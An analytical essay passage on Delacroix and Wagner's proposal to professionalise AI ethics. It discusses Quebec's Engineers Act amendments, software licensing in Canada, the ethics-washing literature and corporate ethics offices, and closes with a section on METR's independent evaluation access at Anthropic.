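Starting small is sensible, but political campaigning is an odd first choice. The Order explains that Quebec reserves an activity for a profession only where there is objective, scientific evidence of a serious risk of harm and proof that only the profession's members are competent to do the work. Lift software could meet that test, because engineers know how to tell whether a lift will stop safely. It is much less obvious what training would qualify someone to decide how a party may target voters. Foster and Miola made the same objection about doctors and abortion.

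The example also fits badly with the article's opening, where Delacroix and Wagner warn against presenting political conflicts as ethical ones. The rules of an election campaign are plainly political. A legislature could decide them openly and then require licensed engineers to check that a system complies, but the licence would matter less than the legislature's decision.

### What the legislature passed

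Delacroix and Wagner treat Bill 29 as still pending and say that the coalition "is lobbying" against it. The bill became law on 24 September 2020, four months before their article appeared. They could have caught this, since their references include a website they consulted on 28 October 2020, after the bill had become law.

The text had changed a good deal on the way.

| Provision | As introduced, June 2019 | As enacted, September 2020 |
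|---|---|---|
| Certifying the results of engineering software (section 2) | Reserved to engineers | Removed |
| Computer systems and software that run a listed work (section 3) | On the list of works | Removed |
| Structures and energy systems (section 3) | Fixed ones on the list; for mobile ones, engineers only certify compliance with mandatory standards | On the list, with no distinction between fixed and mobile |
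| Adding works by regulation (section 3.2) | The government may do so | The government may do so |
| Information technology (section 5) | No exception | Nothing in the Act may prevent a person from engaging in "his information technology activities" |

Legislators dropped both software provisions and added an exception that protects IT work. Delacroix and Wagner had asked for a narrower start, but the bill that legislators cut back already started fairly narrowly, with things like lifts and industrial controllers.

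Section 3.2 lets the government add works by regulation after consulting the Order and the professions office. It was in the bill from the start, so it was not a compromise over software. On a plain reading, it would also do little to bring software under the Act, because the exception for information technology applies to everything in the Act, and a regulation normally cannot override the Act it is made under. The government would probably have to go back to the legislature.

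The Act doesn't define "information technology activities", so the boundary between them and engineering is unclear. Calculations based on engineering models remain reserved when they concern the mechanical systems of most buildings. A programmer who calculates how a lift should brake and writes the code to brake it seems to be doing both engineering and IT. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Comprendre les changements à la Loi sur les ingénieurs* (2020), a guide for its members, reproduces the exception without explaining how to tell the two apart.

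The coalition got most of what it had asked for, but this doesn't show that its lobbying caused the change. The Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Documents tabled under the order to the committee* lists a brief from the coalition in August 2020, along with letters from the AI company Imagia, a council of Canadian innovators and a university's dean of science, but the list cannot show which submissions persuaded anyone. The Order also won some of its points, including the end of the distinction between fixed and mobile works, which it had called foreign to engineering. The president of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, in its statement *A modernized Engineers Act* (2020), called the new law an advance but regretted that it did not open the door to mandatory supervision of construction work.

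### Licences for software elsewhere

The law goes further in other parts of Canada. Engineers Canada, the national body for the engineering regulators, says that most provinces and territories require software engineering work to be done by engineers. The profession has registered software engineers since 1999, so there are more than two decades of experience to show whether licensing works for software. Delacroix and Wagner don't discuss this experience. It isn't very encouraging, because Engineers Canada also reports that regulating the field and enforcing the law have proved difficult.

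In 2023 Alberta began letting people without an engineering licence call themselves software engineers. Protecting a title is in any case weaker than reserving the work for licence holders, since an employer can avoid the restriction by renaming the job.

People still propose licensing AI developers. Mittelstadt suggested starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that professionals need licences but the people who build systems to replace them do not. In Britain, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has called for people in high-stakes AI roles to register as professionals. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the American legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring AI engineers to hold licences, partly to shift control over design from companies to engineers.

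### Can a licence reach the employer?

The hardest question for all these schemes is whether control would shift. Mittelstadt warns that professional ethics directs attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical business models, and he wants an ethics of organisations as well. Corrêa and colleagues recount interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where one answer about responsibility was that "our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Someone in that position may know what a code of ethics requires but be unable to act on it.

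Under Quebec's Engineers Act, nobody may use plans for a listed work unless an engineer has signed and sealed them, and an organisation that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 125,000 Canadian dollars. A company that wants to build a bridge therefore needs the signature of an engineer who could lose her permit for giving it carelessly. If she refuses, the company cannot hand the plans to an unlicensed employee instead. This power to refuse is the best answer to what a profession adds to ordinary regulation of companies. Unfortunately, Delacroix and Wagner concentrate on disciplining members and don't consider it.

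The company can still look for another engineer who will sign. The Act does not require firms that offer engineering services to have their own permits. APIGQ, an association of engineers who work for the Quebec government, wanted this requirement, which would have made the employer answerable too.

A signature also covers only what is in the plans. A licensed engineer might have refused to certify that the software in Uber's test cars could detect a pedestrian, but she could not have decided whether Uber should be testing on public roads. The company and the state that allowed the tests made that decision, and a disciplinary panel for engineers would have had no authority over either.

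## How was the paper received in the debate on ethics washing?

Few scholars seem to have cited Delacroix and Wagner's article. The University of Birmingham's repository page lists 4 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 226 downloads. Both figures probably understate its use, since Scopus counts citations only from publications it indexes, and readers could also download the article from the journal or from Delft's repository. Even several times as many citations would be modest for such a popular subject.

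The paper's wording may be part of the reason. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) report that in April 2024 the database Web of Science held only 20 English-language documents with "ethics washing" or a variant in the title, abstract or keywords. Delacroix and Wagner's abstract and keywords don't contain the phrase, so such a search would have missed their paper.

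Wagner's 2018 chapter, which accused companies of using ethics to escape regulation, seems to have had more influence on this debate than Delacroix and Wagner's paper. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, cite the chapter repeatedly, including for the point that a company can follow its own ethics statement while breaking the law. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, cites it on the first page of his argument. The comparison is loose because the chapter came out more than two years before the paper.

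Van Maanen also cites the 2021 article three times, once on the question of how one should live, once as an example of work that connects ethical principles to the writing of law, and a third time to criticise it.

### Should ethics have a place in governance at all?

Delacroix and Wagner drew on Elettra Bietti's 2020 paper on ethics washing and ethics bashing. Bietti objects to companies that use ethics as a cover, and also to critics who then treat ethics as nothing more than a cover. They agree with her on both points. But Bietti mainly defends moral philosophy as a way of examining what people do, which needs no professional body or sanctions, whereas Delacroix and Wagner think ethical standards will achieve little without them.

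Van Maanen accepts that a company's use of ethics differs from ethics itself, but adds that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, something may be wrong with how people practise it. This is a reasonable reply to Bietti, because defending ethics as inquiry doesn't explain why the inquiry has done so little to restrain companies.

In a 2021 article in the same journal as Delacroix and Wagner's, Niels van Dijk, Simone Casiraghi and Serge Gutwirth warned that ethics was displacing law in the way the EU governs technology. Delacroix and Wagner had made much the same complaint about the Commission's expert group, but their remedy gives ethics a permanent place beside the law. Anyone who thinks ethics tends to push law aside could see that as making the problem worse. Delacroix and Wagner can answer that their standards, unlike the expert group's guidelines, would operate within binding law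 and carry penalties. The EU has since passed the AI Act, so the guidelines did not permanently replace legislation, although they may have delayed it.

### Room to say no

Van Maanen blames ethics washing on the habit of writing lists of principles. His example is a 2019 paper by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who complained that there were too many lists, compared six, and produced their own. He argues that companies are keener to write guidelines than to enforce them, so a list can look strict without changing anything.

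He prefers to start from particular cases. In the 1970s the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked on an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds and beliefs, but they usually agreed about what to do in a specific case and began to disagree only when they discussed the moral reasoning behind it.

Van Maanen thinks Jonsen and Toulmin still relied too much on experts giving moral advice. He would have people study the politics of a technology before they judge it, using four questions, three of which he adapts from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss:

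- Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right moment to act?
- What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and how does the proposed action relate to that?
- Who else should take part in asking and answering?

Much of this is compatible with Delacroix and Wagner, who also distrust finished lists and want the people affected to help work out the standards. Van Maanen's history also supports their choice of medicine as a model. He notes that case-by-case ethics needs the support of a secure institution, and that medical ethics always had one.

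Van Maanen disagrees with Delacroix and Wagner about conflict. They cite Mouffe, Bernard Williams and Geuss, and he takes from these thinkers that deliberation cannot settle every disagreement. He says that Delacroix and Wagner therefore seem to have "overemphasized the constructive character" of the relationship between ethics and regulation. In his view, people also need room to contest a practice or refuse it outright, and critics should be heard even if they offer no alternative.

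This is a fair criticism. Suppose a city council wants software that flags benefit claimants for possible fraud. A forum of professionals and residents could demand accuracy checks and a right of appeal. But those safeguards wouldn't satisfy a resident who thinks the council shouldn't profile claimants at all, and Delacroix and Wagner don't say whether the forum could reject the project. They might reply that this decision belongs to the legislature, which would be consistent with their view that political conflicts should stay political. But the forum would then handle only the milder disagreements.

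Van Maanen's remedy is less convincing. He suggests calling this work "politics" instead of "ethics", because public relations departments would find that label harder to exploit. He offers no evidence for this, and companies are used to politics too. Microsoft and Element AI, for example, openly opposed Quebec's engineering bill as part of a lobbying coalition. Van Maanen also doesn't say who would have the power to act on the answers to his four questions.

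### Inside the companies

Delacroix and Wagner offered little direct evidence about why companies set up ethics boards and guidelines. Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik had already gathered some in a study that appeared nine months before the article, and so wasn't a response to it. Between 2014 and 2019 they observed technology firms and public events on data ethics, drawing on research projects that involved about 200 formal and informal interviews. They added eight or nine interviews (they give both numbers) specifically on company ethics, with campaigners, an ethicist, corporate staff and a member of a company's ethics committee.

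They found that ethics guidelines tended to appear when a company's reputation was suffering and new regulation was possible. Norberto Andrade, a policy manager at Facebook, told them in 2018 that ethics was becoming "an important platform for legal discussions". Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, said much of the debate was really about how to avoid regulation.

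This supports the charge of ethics washing, but the bluntest statements about avoiding regulation come from critics such as Ruiz and Metzinger, not from the companies. Insiders also gave other reasons for doing ethics work. Courtney Bowman, who helped lead the privacy and civil liberties team at the data company Palantir, said its ethics process helped it recruit graduates who would otherwise have refused to work there. A company with that motive might keep its ethics team even after strict laws were passed. Delacroix and Wagner's explanation, that ethics boards exist to prevent regulation, is therefore too narrow.

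The study is more useful on what the ethics teams had the power to do. When Taylor and Dencik asked whether Palantir's team or its outside board of privacy scholars could veto any of the company's activities, Bowman replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." At Facebook, a review in 2016 and 2017 excluded the company's labour practices, while the company was using low-paid workers in poorer countries to check posts for violence and sexual abuse.

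The best counterexample is DeepMind Health, part of the company that Wagner had attacked for processing patients' data without a legal basis. Its ethics committee had no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. The members publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health, once absorbed by Google, could stop Google's parent company from using patient data for profit. The committee was disbanded in 2018, "possibly a victim of its own success", as Taylor and Dencik put it.

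Taylor and Dencik also distinguish between "micro-ethics", which guides individuals in their work, and "macro-ethics", which concerns how society should govern a technology. An engineer may carefully protect privacy in a system that helps the authorities separate migrant children from their parents. She has followed her professional code, but doing so has drawn attention away from the larger question of how society should govern such a system. This argument is close to Mittelstadt's objection to professional ethics.

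But Taylor and Dencik want to keep ethics and law connected. They want regulation and enforcement to make companies trustworthy, and they point to Germany's data ethics commission, whose job was to suggest possible legislation. Its chair, Christiane Woopen, asked what yardstick a democracy could use other than ethical and fundamental values. This is close to the mutual support Delacroix and Wagner have in mind. The British government, by contrast, gave a similar body only an advisory role.

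### How can outsiders recognise a serious ethics office?

Biddle and colleagues take up the more practical problem of how a journalist, customer or regulator can find out whether a company's advertised ethics office has any effect. They drew up a framework of concepts and questions that an investigator could use, but did not study a sample of companies. They don't cite Delacroix and Wagner.

They define ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to match it. Outsiders can check behaviour more easily than motives, so this definition avoids a difficulty in Delacroix and Wagner's argument. It doesn't matter whether a company set up its ethics board to delay a law, to attract graduates or out of sincere concern, as long as someone can compare its promises with its conduct.

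The next step is to ask whether the office has power. Biddle and colleagues borrow a theory from organisational research of the 1970s, which sets three conditions:

1. The office copes with uncertainty that affects the organisation, such as how the public or regulators will react to a new system.
2. The organisation cannot easily replace it, because its members combine ethical and technical expertise that is scarce elsewhere.
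3. It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly and substantially disrupt the organisation.

An office that meets all three conditions has some power. Google's short-lived ethics council would not have met them all. Its unpaid outside members were to meet four times a year and give advice that the company could ignore.

Investigators can then ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether the office has ever rejected one, and whether other departments obeyed. They should also look at the office's budget and staff, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees are free to criticise the company. If a company advertises its ethics but won't answer these questions, Biddle and colleagues treat its silence as a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not as proof. This is sensible, because the company chose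 to advertise its ethics.

The condition of centrality is hard to meet, however, because closing an office whose main job is to stop harmful projects might speed up the company's work. The office becomes indispensable only if something else makes its approval necessary. Biddle and colleagues name three sources of such pressure, and admit that each is difficult to sustain: the public and the market, governments, and powerful people such as investors or staff who are hard to replace. A law that forbids a company to sell a system without proper review is probably the most dependable of these, which supports Delacroix and Wagner's view that ethics needs legal backing.

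Power doesn't guarantee that an ethics office will act well either. Biddle and colleagues describe a "co-opted" office, which might insist on informed consent from research subjects while helping managers hide misconduct elsewhere. Such an office would pass the test for power, but the company would still be ethics washing, so they also ask who monitors the office.

### METR at Anthropic

This section now applies Bovens's questions about accountability to a case that arose more than five years after Delacroix and Wagner's article. On 15 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

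Anthropic has to explain its models and safety practices to METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be "publicly accountable" but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its duty to explain rests on that pledge and a private agreement.

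METR is now in a much better position to question Anthropic. Under the earlier terms, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and Anthropic has no veto, according to Boero in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

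METR judges Anthropic's risk claims and has already disagreed with the company in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks of AI doing AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

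The public is in a weaker position to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of what matters.

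METR can publish an unfavourable review, which might influence customers, investors or legislators. It has no legal power to fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model. Bad publicity may count as a consequence under Bovens's test, but it falls short of the effective sanctions that Delacroix and Wagner ask for.
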